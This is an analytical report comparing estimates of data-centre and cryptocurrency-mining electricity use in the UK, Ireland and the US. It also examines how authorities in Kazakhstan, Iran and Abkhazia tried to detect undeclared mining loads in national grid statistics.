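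In 2026, news stories reported that data centres use about 6% of the UK's electricity, a much higher figure. *UK data centres now consume 5.9% of national electricity*, a web page from the electricity supplier Fuse Energy, cites another article for the figure. *UK and US data centres now consume around 6% of national electricity*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), attributes it to the 2026 Global Data Centre Report by the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), which the IET calls a think tank. According to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*, the IDCA used data from the IEA, the World Bank, other UN bodies, governments, and data-centre developers and operators. None of the three accounts mentions meter readings.

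Taken literally, 5.9% of UK demand in 2025 is 19 TWh, or an average of nearly 2,200 MW. If the IDCA meant a share of final consumption, the figure is about 16 TWh.

| Estimate | Period and area | TWh | Average load | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business premises statistics | 2023, England and Wales | 2.6 | 297 MW | Meters matched by a program |
| Shah | 2023, Great Britain | 4.1 | 468 MW | Meters matched by hand |
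| Shah | 2024, Great Britain | 4.5 | 512 MW | Meters matched by hand |
| NESO | 2023, Great Britain | 7.6 | 868 MW | Capacity and assumed use |
| IDCA, from its 5.9% share | 2026 report, UK | 16–19 | 1,900–2,200 MW | Mixed sources |

Growth since 2024 cannot explain the difference between 4.5 TWh and 16 TWh or more, because consumption in the whole commercial sector, where the department counts data centres, grew by only 1.0 TWh in 2025. Enterprise data centres could explain some of the difference, but to explain all of it they would have to use at least two and a half times as much electricity as all the commercial ones. At 19 TWh, data centres would use the equivalent of 28% of the electricity in a sector that includes every shop, office and hotel in the country. The IDCA probably based its estimate on capacity, as NESO did, but with a longer list of sites or higher assumptions about their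 use.

City AM's *Britain's data centres are eating the grid* reports that London's 271 data centres use 69% more power than the capital's 3.49 million homes. Even at 2,700 kWh per home, well below the UK average, that would be about 16 TWh, or nearly half of the city's electricity. Shah's meter readings contradict this, giving London's data centres 1.7 TWh, or 5%. City AM also counts more sites in London than the 259 that Shah lists for all of Great Britain, so its count may include small, private or unfinished ones.

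These disagreements are about declared sites that their owners advertise. Using only public information, competent organisations have produced totals that differ by more than 1,000 MW, so an analyst who subtracted one of these estimates from a national figure could easily find a large "undeclared" load that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

### Ireland's count from customer records

Ireland's electricity system is much smaller than the UK's, with 32,986 GWh of metered consumption in 2025. A 100 MW site would use 2.7% of that, ten times its share in the UK. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) published its figure for data-centre consumption in 2025 on 7 July 2026, only about six months after the year ended.

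The CSO's source data have no category for data centres either. Its staff search the customer records for the names of known operators and consult industry reports and the internet. They also work out what business each of the highest-consuming customers is in. This approach is very close to Shah's, and it also depends on access to individual customers' records.

| Year | Data centres, GWh | Average load, MW | All other customers, GWh | Data centres' share |
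|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 142 | 23,360 | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 169 | 23,874 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 201 | 23,963 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 249 | 24,548 | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 284 | 24,015 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 345 | 24,025 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 458 | 24,493 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 602 | 24,551 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 724 | 24,242 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 794 | 24,930 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 875 | 25,324 | 23% |

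In 2024, Irish data centres used about one and a half times as much electricity as Shah found for data centres in all of Great Britain, although the two counts may treat enterprise sites differently. Between 2019 and 2023, Irish metered consumption rose by 4,076 GWh, or 15%, and data centres accounted for 94% of the increase. A foreign analyst who saw only the total would have noticed the large increase, but electric heating, new housing or population growth might have seemed just as likely a cause as data centres.

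Customer size alone is not enough to separate data centres from other businesses. The CSO's group of "large energy users" consumed 10,812 GWh in 2025. Even if every data centre belonged to this group, other businesses would account for nearly 3,150 GWh of that, an average of 360 MW.

The CSO has compiled quarterly figures for the first time, going back to 2015. They show that household demand jumps every winter, while data centres use a little more electricity in almost every quarter. The slowdown the CSO notes in the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 comes from the calendar, because January to March has one or two fewer days than the quarter before it. Average data centre load rose from 829 MW at the end of 2024 to 843 MW in early 2025 and 902 MW in the last quarter of that year. A load this steady should be easiest to see in summer, when household demand is low.

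In the column for all other customers, consumption fell by 533 GWh in 2019 and rose by 688 GWh in 2024. A 100 MW site that started on 1 January would add 876 GWh, more than any one-year rise in that column. A single large site might therefore exceed Ireland's detection floor, but only after someone had identified the declared data centres and subtracted their consumption. These data centres added between 70 and 144 MW of average load every year from 2021 to 2025, so an undeclared 100 MW site would otherwise look like a normal year's growth in the industry.

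## Cryptocurrency mines and data centres in US electricity data

Cryptocurrency mines and data centres have added many gigawatts to US electricity demand since about 2019. Nearly all of them operate openly and pay their bills, but the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, still has no complete count of either. Ireland's statisticians can count data centres by searching customer records for the whole country, but the EIA has no such records. The roughly 3,000 US utilities mostly send it totals for broad groups of customers.

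### What the EIA collects

Nearly every US power plant reports its generation on Form 923. Utilities use Form 861 to report their sales to residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers. The organisations that balance supply and demand in each region report hourly demand on Form 930. The EIA combines the annual figures into one national table of supply and use.

| Series | What it records | Usual delay |
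|---|---|---|
| Form 923 | Generation at each power plant | About two months for monthly figures, ten for final annual ones |
| Form 861 | Sales by customer class | About ten months, or two for a monthly version from a sample of utilities |
| Form 930 | Hourly demand in each region | A day or less |
| Annual supply and use | The national balance | About ten months |

Only the hourly figures are published quickly. When the EIA estimated national demand for 2023 at the start of February 2024, its monthly statistics ran only to November, so it used hourly data for December. But a single site is hard to detect in the hourly total for a large region. Demand on the main Texas grid averages about 50,000 MW, so a 100 MW site would add about 0.2%, far less than a slightly warmer afternoon does.

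The American balance has a residual too, under the name "losses and unaccounted for". The EIA finds it by subtraction:

losses and unaccounted for = generation + imports − exports − sales − direct use

Direct use is electricity that a plant's owner consumes on site, as an autoproducer does. All other electricity that never reaches a paying customer's meter is counted in a single line, which includes heat lost in the wires, theft and reporting mistakes. In the early 2020s this line came to around 200 TWh a year, or roughly 5% of supply, an average of about 23,000 MW.

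Most of this line must be technical losses, but the table does not separate them from the rest. The line also changes by several TWh from year to year, and 4 TWh equals 460 MW of average load. A 100 MW site missing from the sales figures would add 0.9 TWh, less than 0.5% of the line. Britain's statistical difference is a much better place to look for such a site, because British statisticians subtract losses first.

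### Estimating the mines from above

A cryptocurrency mine is a building, or often a row of shipping containers, full of specialised computers that compete to solve puzzles for new coins. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners go where it is cheap, and they can move their machines quickly when prices change. The industry grew rapidly in the United States from 2019, and many more miners arrived after China cracked down on mining in 2021.

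The EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) gives two estimates of the mines' power use. The first starts from a worldwide index kept by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge. The index uses the public records of Bitcoin, the largest mined currency, from which anyone can infer roughly how many guesses the world's miners make each second. It multiplies that number by the electricity a typical machine uses per guess. If the network makes 500 million trillion guesses a second and the machines use 30 joules per trillion, the miners draw 15 GW.

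Nobody knows which machines are running, so Cambridge assumes that miners behave rationally and gives a range. For 2023 the range was 67 to 240 TWh worldwide, with a best estimate of 120 TWh. The EIA multiplied this range by the American share of mining, about 38%. That share was a weak basis for the calculation because Cambridge's latest figure was two years old, from January 2022, and the share had risen from 3.4% in the two years before that. The result was 25 to 91 TWh, or 0.6% to 2.3% of national consumption.

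### Counting the mines from below

For the second estimate, EIA staff compiled a list of mining sites from trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches and letters that mining companies had written in 2022 in reply to questions from members of Congress. They found 137 sites and could put a maximum power figure on 101 of them, which came to 10,275 MW. They had both a power figure and a location for only 52 sites, which were spread over 21 states, with most in Texas, Georgia and New York.

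The 101 sites averaged just over 100 MW each, close to the 100 MW data centre in the invented example at the start. The EIA divided their total by average national demand of about 450,000 MW and got a share of 2.3%. This somewhat overstates the mines' share, because the total is a maximum and the national figure is an average. Based on what a few operators said, the EIA thought that mines might run at about 80% of capacity, and the table below uses that assumption.

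| Estimate of US mining | TWh a year | Average load | Share of US consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge index, lower bound | 25 | 2,900 MW | 0.6% |
| Cambridge index, best estimate | 46 | 5,200 MW | 1.2% |
| Cambridge index, upper bound | 91 | 10,400 MW | 2.3% |
| EIA's list of sites at 80% use | 72 | 8,200 MW | 1.8% |

The two methods roughly agree, since the list's total falls inside the Cambridge range. But the range is 7,500 MW wide, enough for 75 sites of 100 MW. The list's total leaves out the 36 sites without a power figure and any sites that the staff had never heard of. It may also include capacity that companies quoted but had not yet built or did not use.

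Mining therefore used several gigawatts, probably more than 5,000 MW, without appearing in the national statistics as mining. Utilities had metered and billed it as ordinary commercial or industrial sales. Because the miners paid for their electricity, they added only a little to "losses and unaccounted for", through extra loss in the wires. If they had taken the same 72 TWh without paying, that category would have risen by more than a third, and the EIA would almost certainly have noticed.

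Some mining is visible in the EIA's own Form 923 data. Using press articles and company reports, the agency connected mines to five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. These plants had been running well below capacity until 2021, when miners moved in and combined generation rose sharply. Direct use also took a growing share of the output. A sudden rise in a plant's generation, with little of the extra power sold, is a good clue to a new load next door, and an analyst could look for this pattern at every plant in the country without asking anyone. The EIA, however, already knew about the miners when it checked the plant records.

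An analyst relying on the clue would also have missed most of the capacity, since many of the sites had no connection to a particular plant. At Rockdale, Texas, two large mines on the site of a former aluminium smelter had expected loads of up to 500 MW each. A smelter also draws a large, steady load, so an analyst who saw only the power going to Rockdale might have concluded that the smelter had reopened.

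Grid operators knew more about mining load than the statisticians did. The Texas operator, ERCOT, had requests from miners to connect 41 GW of new capacity and had approved planning studies for 9 GW. It also ran a programme in which large users, many of them miners, agreed to switch off up to 1,530 MW at peak demand. This behaviour is unusual, so a load that switches off whenever power gets expensive is probably a mine, and hourly data for a small enough area could reveal it.

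### The survey that ended in court

The EIA decided to survey the miners to replace these estimates with measurements. The White House budget office, which must approve government surveys, gave it emergency clearance on 26 January 2024. The agency planned to run the mandatory survey monthly from February to July, using a new form, EIA-862.

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, a mining company with a site at Rockdale, sued in federal court in Texas that February. They argued that no emergency justified skipping the usual period for public comment. The judge temporarily blocked the survey, and within days the EIA settled, agreeing to end the emergency collection and destroy the answers it had received.

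So the best official figure for American mining still comes from a list that EIA staff compiled from news articles and company reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector*, a briefing for members of Congress, still lists better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government. The court case was about procedure, and the government could have used the normal process if it had wanted the information badly enough. Still, the case shows that a statistical office can go years without an answer even when it has the right question and the legal power to ask it.

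### What the sales figures showed

The Form 861 sales figures did show signs of computing load at the state level. In June 2024 the EIA reported that national sales to commercial customers had grown by only 14 TWh, or 1%, between 2019 and 2023. But sales had risen by a combined 42 TWh in the ten states with the most growth and fallen by a combined 28 TWh in the other 40. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gained 14 TWh, an average of 1,600 MW. Texas gained 13 TWh. In North Dakota, where developers had built large computing sites, commercial sales rose by 37%, but this was only 2.6 TWh, or an average of about 300 MW.

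A 300 MW load was obvious in North Dakota's figures but would have been too small to notice in the national figure, as Slough's data centres were in Britain's. The state figures could only suggest where to look, and the EIA needed its knowledge of the industry to connect the growth with computing. The EIA could not divide the Texas increase between mines, data centres and other new demand.

Oregon went through a similar change. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use to about* (2026) reports that the share reached about 23% within a decade, and that data centres accounted for 96% of the growth in the state's power sales since 2020. In Ireland, the corresponding figure for 2019 to 2023 was 94%.

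### Estimating data centres from their equipment

The usual figure for American data centres comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarises it as about 176 TWh in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency. That is 4.4% of national electricity consumption, or an average load of about 20,100 MW.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), an update from Berkeley Lab, estimates data centres' electricity use from equipment shipments, without meter readings. The researchers multiply the number of servers and other devices shipped by the modelled annual electricity use of each device, then add cooling energy from simulations of different building types. They project that data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.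 The previous report projected a range of 6.7% to 12% for 2028.

Estimates of data-centre load based on server counts are weakest in their multipliers. If a million servers draw an average of 500 watts each, their total load is 500 MW. Engineers account for cooling and other overheads by multiplying this load by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power of the whole building divided by the power of the computing equipment. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) gives PUE values from about 1.1 in the largest modern sites to more than 2.0 in small or medium ones, so the same servers could need 550 MW or more than 1,000 MW. The 500-watt average is also uncertain, because the computing equipment may be working at anything from under 10% to nearly 100% of its capacity, and some of the servers shipped are idle or have been scrapped.

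Company reports are little help in checking the estimate. Most of the largest operators publish one electricity total for the whole company, according to Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Amazon's total could include its warehouses and grocery stores. Of 13 major operators that researchers examined in 2024, only Meta and Apple regularly published a separate figure for data centres.

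Researchers can also add up the electricity use of individual sites. A Harvard-led study covered 403 very large, or "hyperscale", data centres. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026), they used 82 TWh in the 12 months from May 2024. This is an average of about 23 MW per site, more than ten times the average for the British sites whose meters Shah found. The 82 TWh total is less than half of Berkeley Lab's total for the year before, but the laboratory also counts smaller sites and the server rooms of ordinary companies.

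### Why the sales figures cannot check the estimate

Commercial customers bought about 1,400 TWh in 2023. Berkeley Lab estimated that data centres used 176 TWh that year, up from 76 TWh in 2018. The increase of 100 TWh is equivalent to a continuous load of 11,400 MW. If every data centre were classed as commercial, data centres would account for an eighth of commercial sales in 2023, and their growth should be visible in the sales data. But commercial sales rose by 14 TWh over four of those five years.

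Three explanations could reconcile the laboratory's estimate with the sales figures. Offices and shops may have used much less electricity, which is plausible because more efficient lighting was spreading and many people were still working from home after the pandemic. Some data centres may have been buying power as industrial customers, or the laboratory may have overestimated the growth. The sales figures fit all three about equally well, and a combination is most likely.

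Cryptocurrency mines and data centres are hard to identify in US electricity data partly because utilities classify their customers differently. Some use the customer's line of business, while others use its power demand or tariff. One utility may therefore count a 100 MW data centre as commercial while another counts an identical one as industrial. A computer room inside an office block usually shares the building's meter, so its consumption is counted as the office's. Electricity that a site generates for its own use is not recorded as a sale.

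Utilities know much more than they report. ARI's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* acknowledges that a utility or grid operator can track the total load at any one site. Before connecting a site, the utility also asks what peak demand to expect. Grid engineers also notice when data centres disconnect suddenly. In 2024 a voltage fluctuation in Virginia caused 60 of them to switch to backup generators at once, and operators had to cut power station output quickly. Events of this kind have removed about 1,500 MW of load at once. Engineers noticed the Virginia event immediately, but over a year it would make no difference to any figure the EIA publishes.

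On-site generation is harder to track. ARI describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran 20 unpermitted gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Tennessee before the site had its full grid connection. Colossus was one of the best-known data centres in the world at the time, yet the turbines came to light because civil society groups paid for flights over the site.

### A sixfold range for the world

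Global estimates are further apart than the American ones. Wang and colleagues cite a review in the journal *Joule* that found published figures for 2020 ranging from 196 to 1,200 TWh, or 22,000 to 137,000 MW of average load. The difference is about a quarter of the average load of the United States, even though 2020 was already well in the past.

Wang and colleagues see weaknesses in both ways of estimating electricity use. Estimates based on equipment multiply one uncertain number by another, and operators under cost or regulatory pressure may understate their use. Estimates based on national statistics start from real meter readings, but official figures often include data centres under a broad commercial or communications heading.

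One proposal is to use AI to find data centres by the pattern of their electricity demand. Unlike an office or a shopping centre, a data centre uses a high and fairly constant amount of power day and night. In the studies cited for this proposal, such classifiers were more than 85 to 90% accurate at telling data centres from other buildings.

Even with that accuracy, most of the meters flagged in a search could be false alarms. If an analyst had readings from 10,000 large meters, 100 of them at data centres, and the classifier were right 90% of the time for both data centres and other buildings, it would find 90 of the data centres but also flag 990 other buildings. Only one flagged meter in 12 would be a data centre. A utility that can send someone to look may find that acceptable. Steady factories and cryptocurrency mines would be among the most likely false alarms. Maksimov notes that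 training makes demand jump up and down within a second, so the classifier may miss some AI sites. The method needs readings from individual meters, which foreign analysts do not have.

### The new data-centre survey

The EIA tried again in 2026, more cautiously and this time with data centres. In March it announced three voluntary pilot studies, using web forms in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies with data centres in those places and asked each to report on at least one site. The pilots included questions about on-site generation. In April the EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had pressed for a mandatory survey, that a second round would cover at least three more states and finish by the end of September (EIA, 2026).

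On 27 November the EIA proposed a permanent survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would go each year to every data centre with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, about 1,400 respondents. The EIA justified the survey by saying that no existing source comprehensively measures data centre energy use. It intends to run the survey in 2027, covering 2026, and is taking comments until 26 January. The EIA does not state in its notice whether companies would have to answer.

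The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December, requires utilities to report separately the electricity they sell to data centres, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) notes that the law also covers cryptocurrency mines. The EIA will have to revise Form 861, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Federal regulators have also approved a register of customers that use 50 MW or more in PJM, the grid region covering much of the eastern United States.

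The change to Form 861 is probably more useful than the survey for finding an undeclared site. The EIA can send Form EIA-872 only to operators it knows about, and its list of mines had the same limit. Utilities would report their sales to the same sites whether or not the operators had answered the survey. If utilities in one state reported selling 900 GWh more to computing customers in a year than the operators there reported buying, the EIA would have a discrepancy about the size of one 100 MW site's annual use, and a short list of utilities to ask.

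This would work only if the utility knew what its customer did and labelled the account correctly. A company that told its utility it ran a plastics factory would still be listed as an industrial customer on the revised form. Outsiders also could not make the comparison in detail, because the EIA plans to publish only totals from the survey, under a law that protects what companies tell government statisticians.

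## Undeclared cryptocurrency mining in Kazakhstan, Iran, Abkhazia and Malaysia

Most American miners worked in the open, although no government form had a category for them. In Kazakhstan, Iran, Malaysia and Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, many miners hid from the authorities because they had no licence or were stealing electricity. All four governments wanted to find them. Their mines are the closest real examples of the loads in question. They are buildings full of computers that run day and night and draw tens or hundreds of megawatts in total, and no official record correctly identifies them.

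| Place | Size of the grid | Estimated unreported load | Basis of the estimate | How long it took to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 13,000 MW on average in 2021 | 340 to 1,200 MW | Energy ministry, method unpublished | About four months after miners began to arrive |
| Iran | Over 70,000 MW at the summer peak | 1,200 to 2,400 MW | Officials' machine counts and a fall in demand | Officials complained by mid-2019 and were still searching in 2026 |
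| Abkhazia | 340 MW on average in 2021 | Roughly 100 MW | Calculated from the utility's figures | The utility knew of some sites early, but not the total |
| Malaysia | Around 20,000 MW at the peak, on the mainland | 160 to 230 MW | Calculated from the utility's financial losses | Inspectors found premises one by one from 2020 |

### Kazakhstan's jump in consumption

After China began its crackdown on mining in May 2021, many miners moved their machines to neighbouring Kazakhstan, where coal power was plentiful and state regulation kept it cheap. The Cambridge centre that tracks Bitcoin mining estimated that Kazakhstan's share of the world total rose from 6% in January to 18% in August. On 30 September the energy minister, Magzum Mirzagaliyev, announced that electricity consumption had grown by 7% in a year and, citing the national grid operator, KEGOC, blamed mining (Government of Kazakhstan,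 2021). By November his deputy, Murat Zhurebekov, was calling the growth "abnormal" and put it at about 8% over ten months, or 1,000 to 1,200 MW (*Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry*, The Astana Times, 2021).

KEGOC has to match generation to demand hour by hour, so it could see the increase before the annual statistics came out. Those later showed a slightly smaller jump. The Government of Kazakhstan (2022) reports that consumption rose 6.1% in 2021, to 113.89 TWh, after average growth of 2% a year until then. Of the 6.5 TWh increase, 2% growth would have accounted for 2.1 TWh. The remaining 4.4 TWh is an average of about 500 MW over the year. Most of the new miners arrived after May, so their load at the end of the year may have been closer to 1,000 MW.

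KEGOC also began to cut the miners' supply in October, which lowered the annual total. KEGOC's *Operational Report* for 2021 lists reductions of 83 GWh in October, 202 GWh in November and 200 GWh in December. The November cut was equivalent to switching off 280 MW for the whole month.

The jump was easy to see because growth had been steady in the years before. Qazaq Green's *Mining Gambit* (2022), an article in a Kazakh energy magazine, gives 2% growth for 2020 as well, so a rebound from the pandemic does not seem to explain the jump. A single 100 MW site running all year would have raised growth from 2% to 2.8%, which probably nobody would have called abnormal.

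Consumption in the southern part of the grid grew by 12%, which gave officials a hint about where to look. But they couldn't tell from the national or regional totals which miners had registered. The statistical difference wouldn't have helped either, to the extent that unregistered miners bought their power. KEGOC's report describes new penalties for power companies that sold electricity to "grey" miners, as Kazakhs call the unregistered ones, and an arrangement to recover the income from past sales.

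### How much of the mining was unregistered

In November 2021 Kazakhstan had 50 registered mining companies, which used about 600 MW. Official estimates of unregistered mining varied widely. Mirzagaliyev put illegal mining at 340 MW, according to Gkritsi's *Kazakh Authorities Bust 202MW of Illegal Crypto Mines* (2022). Also in November 2021, Cyprus Mail's *Crypto boom strains Kazakhstan's coal-powered energy grid* (2021) reported a ministry estimate of up to 1,200 MW. Together with the registered miners' use, that would be about 8% of the country's generating capacity.

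Zhurebekov gave 1,000 to 1,200 MW as the whole increase in national demand, while Qazaq Green gave the same range as the consumption of all mining farms, half of them grey. The ministry's upper estimate for grey miners alone was also 1,200 MW. All three figures may well come from one number, the increase in demand, that people described differently. If miners caused all of that increase and registered miners used 600 MW, unregistered miners used the remaining 400 to 600 MW. This subtraction is crude, since some registered miners were already running in 2020 and some of the increase was ordinary growth, but the result is much closer to the minister's 340 MW than to 1,200 MW.

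KEGOC's annual report puts miners' consumption at more than 1,000 MW, "excluding the shadow mining consumption". The gap between this and the 600 MW of registered mining may be partly due to timing. The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners* (2022) reports that 146 firms involved in mining had registered by the New Year. When a miner registered, its load moved from the undeclared total to the registered one without any increase in electricity use.

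None of these sources explains how the ministry estimated grey mining. Zhurebekov also did not explain how the authorities would locate the farms, which owners often hid in basements or abandoned factories. Unnamed sources told reporters that satellites could detect the farms' heat.

### What inspectors found

Inspectors made most of the discoveries. Over a few days in February 2022, officials from the energy ministry and the police shut down illegal mines with a combined capacity of 202 MW, about 60% of the minister's estimate of illegal mining and 17% of the higher estimate. Gkritsi, following the ministry, reports 13 mines, while the Government of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining* reports 34 sites. According to Qazaq Green, 128 MW was in the Turkestan region, in the south, which would fit the rapid growth in consumption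 there. Gkritsi gives only 3.28 MW for the same region, but her regional figures add up to far less than 202 MW, while Qazaq Green's come close to it.

Another 106 mines stopped by the middle of March, 55 of them voluntarily, CoinDesk reported. Investigators forced the other 51 to close on suspicion of evading tax and customs duties, or of putting equipment in special economic zones without permission. The government also found that the brother of former president Nursultan Nazarbayev and the chairman of a power company were involved in mining. Meter readers might have hesitated to report mines that belonged to such people.

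A mining farm could sit next to the grid operator's own equipment without appearing in its records. In November 2021 inspectors found containers of mining machines near a 500-kilovolt substation. KEGOC, the grid operator, said the containers stood on the premises of a transformer maintenance firm, which had held a connection with a declared capacity of 0.3 MW since 2007. The machines belonged to a different company that took its power through that firm. KEGOC also said it had no legal right to inspect customers, even to look for grey miners. A 0.3 MW connection could supply about a hundred mining machines. If the farm was drawing more than 0.3 MW, comparing the connection's declared capacity with its actual load would have exposed it.

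Orda.kz's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* reports a longer-running scheme in the east of the country. Power companies spent two years secretly selling miners electricity meant for households and social facilities, until financial investigators and the security service exposed them. The outlet gives the amount as more than 50 megawatt-hours, about what a city of 50,000 to 70,000 people uses in a year. The unit must be wrong, because 50 MWh would run only two mining machines for a year. A continuous 50 MW would be about right for such a city at Kazakhstan's average consumption per person. If so, nobody noticed a load of that size in national statistics for two years, and the companies that read the meters had a reason not to report it.

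Kazakhstan has since tried to get large miners to declare their load by offering them power. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, the state has set aside 300 MW from one large coal plant for approved miners, who must hand over part of the coins they mine. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (2026) reports that each applicant needs a data centre of at least 150 MW at a single address, so the government should know where these loads are.

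### Iran's competing figures

Iran sells electricity to most customers at heavily subsidised prices but charges licensed miners a higher tariff linked to export prices, so miners can save a great deal by posing as another type of customer. According to Ynetnews' *The black market drain*, illegal mining farms use household, agricultural and factory connections, and some bypass the meter altogether. Only those that bypass the meter add to losses or the statistical difference.

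Iranian officials have blamed mining for the country's power problems since at least mid-2019, when they attributed a 7% rise in national consumption to it, according to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher. They have given later estimates in megawatts.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Load | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Grid operator Tavanir, for licensed mines | 209 MW | Records of 50 licensed centres |
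| May 2021 | Calculated, if 85% of mining was unlicensed | About 1,180 MW unlicensed | 209 MW taken as the other 15% |
| Summer 2025 | Tavanir, for all mining | Nearly 2,000 MW | Not explained |
| Summer 2025 | Tavanir, for illegal machines | 2,400 MW | Fall in demand during an internet outage |
| Late 2025 | Head of Tehran province's electricity distributor | Over 1,400 MW, 95% of it illegal | 427,000 machines |

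The 2021 figures come from Fortune (2021), and the calculation depends on a percentage of unknown origin. The 2,400 MW estimate is the most interesting because it rests on a measurement. Power consumption in Iran fell by that amount during a nationwide internet outage in the 2025 conflict with Israel. Mining machines stop earning when they can't exchange data with the rest of the network, and Iran International reports that Tavanir attributed the fall to the shutdown of over 900,000 machines.

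Dividing 2,400 MW by 900,000 gives 2.7 kW per machine, which is what a common mining machine draws. Tavanir probably calculated the number of machines from the fall in demand, in which case neither figure confirms the other. The fall may also have had other causes. A war that shuts down the internet also closes offices, shops and factories, and a cooler summer day reduces air conditioning. Coinspeaker's *Iranian Government Slams Crypto Mining for 15-20% of Power Deficit Crisis* puts national demand that summer at over 70,000 MW, so the fall was only 3.4% of the peak. A better test would compare each region's demand in the hours just before and after the connection failed, but neither account gives such a comparison.

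Tavanir's other figure, nearly 2,000 MW, is also hard to reconcile with the size of the grid. The company's deputy director, Mohammad Allahdad, said this was about 5% of consumption and up to 20% of the power deficit. If 2,000 MW is 5% of consumption, the national load is 40,000 MW. That may be a reasonable yearly average, but it is far below the summer peak, when the shortages are worst. At a peak of 70,000 MW, 2,000 MW is under 3% of the load.

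A rough estimate using data from outside Iran is lower. The analytics company Elliptic estimated in 2021 that Iran did about 4.5% of the world's Bitcoin mining. Applying that share to the Cambridge centre's best estimate of Bitcoin's worldwide electricity consumption in 2023, 120 TWh, gives about 620 MW. The top of the Cambridge range gives 1,230 MW. Tavanir's figures could still be right, because the share and the consumption estimate are from different years and Iranian miners may use older machines that need more power for the same work. The head of a licensed mining company also told Naharnet (2024) that miners hide their location with virtual private networks, which would make Iran's share look too small.

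Officials have an obvious reason to prefer a high figure, because illegal miners are a more convenient explanation for blackouts than ageing power stations, low prices or a lack of investment. Even by Tavanir's account, at least 80% of the deficit had other causes. CoinGeek's *Illegal crypto mining threatens Iran power grid* cites an Iranian official's warning that the country's power producers would be unable to meet a third of demand in 2026. A third of 70,000 MW is about 23,000 MW, about ten times the highest estimate for mining.

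Iranian authorities have relied heavily on informers to find the machines. Fortune reported in 2021 that the government was using spies to look for miners in places ranging from homes to mosques. By late 2024 the state electricity company was promising $725 to anyone who reported an unlicensed farm. Miners responded by renting several flats and spreading their machines among them. Officials were still offering rewards for tips in June 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn*). On 2 December the Russian news agency Prime reported that Iran's parliament had amended the law to ban mining without a permit. Seven years after the first complaints, then, the government still had no good count of the machines.

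### Abkhazia, where 100 MW is a third of the load

Abkhazia gets most of its electricity free from the Enguri hydroelectric plant, which it shares with the rest of Georgia. According to the Georgian business news site BM.GE, the region used 2.96 TWh in 2021, 16% more than the year before and more than Tbilisi, Georgia's capital. This is an average load of 338 MW, about 47 MW more than in 2020.

On a grid this small, a 100 MW site would raise average load by almost a third, which would be obvious in the statistics. Two comparisons between years show differences of about that size. According to OC Media, an engineer at the state electricity company, Chernomorenergo, said during a later tourist season that Abkhazia was using 6.5 GWh a day, 2.5 GWh more than in 2019. That increase is equivalent to 104 MW running around the clock. The energy minister, Batal Mushba, has since said that consumption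 peaked at almost 3 TWh in 2022 and has fallen to almost 2.1 TWh. He credits the campaign against illegal connections for the fall, which is also equivalent to about 100 MW.

JAMnews' *If cryptocurrency mining isn't stopped, Abkhazia will sink into darkness* quotes the head of Chernomorenergo as saying that mining consumed 350 GWh, more than half of the current deficit. The article also equates this with nine hours of the whole region's consumption every day, or 37.5% of the total. That implies total consumption of about 930 GWh, which is roughly what Abkhazia uses in a winter. If the estimate covers the five months from November to March, mining drew nearly 100 MW on average, compared with 40 MW if it covers a full year.

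Several figures are about 100 MW, but two of them are changes in total consumption, and mining was not the only cause of those changes. Consumption was already growing before the boom. *Abkhazia, Georgia's Energy Security at Risk*, an article from 2016, cites the technical director of the Enguri plant as saying that use rose by almost 10% in one winter. Electricity costs households very little there, so more people may have started to heat their homes with it.

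The 0.9 TWh fall that Mushba cited has a different problem. Abkhazia has had rolling blackouts, at one stage for six hours a day, so some of the fall must come from rationing, which would have cut consumption by homes and hotels as well as miners. Caucasian Knot, which reported Mushba's remarks, questions how well the company's data support the link with mining.

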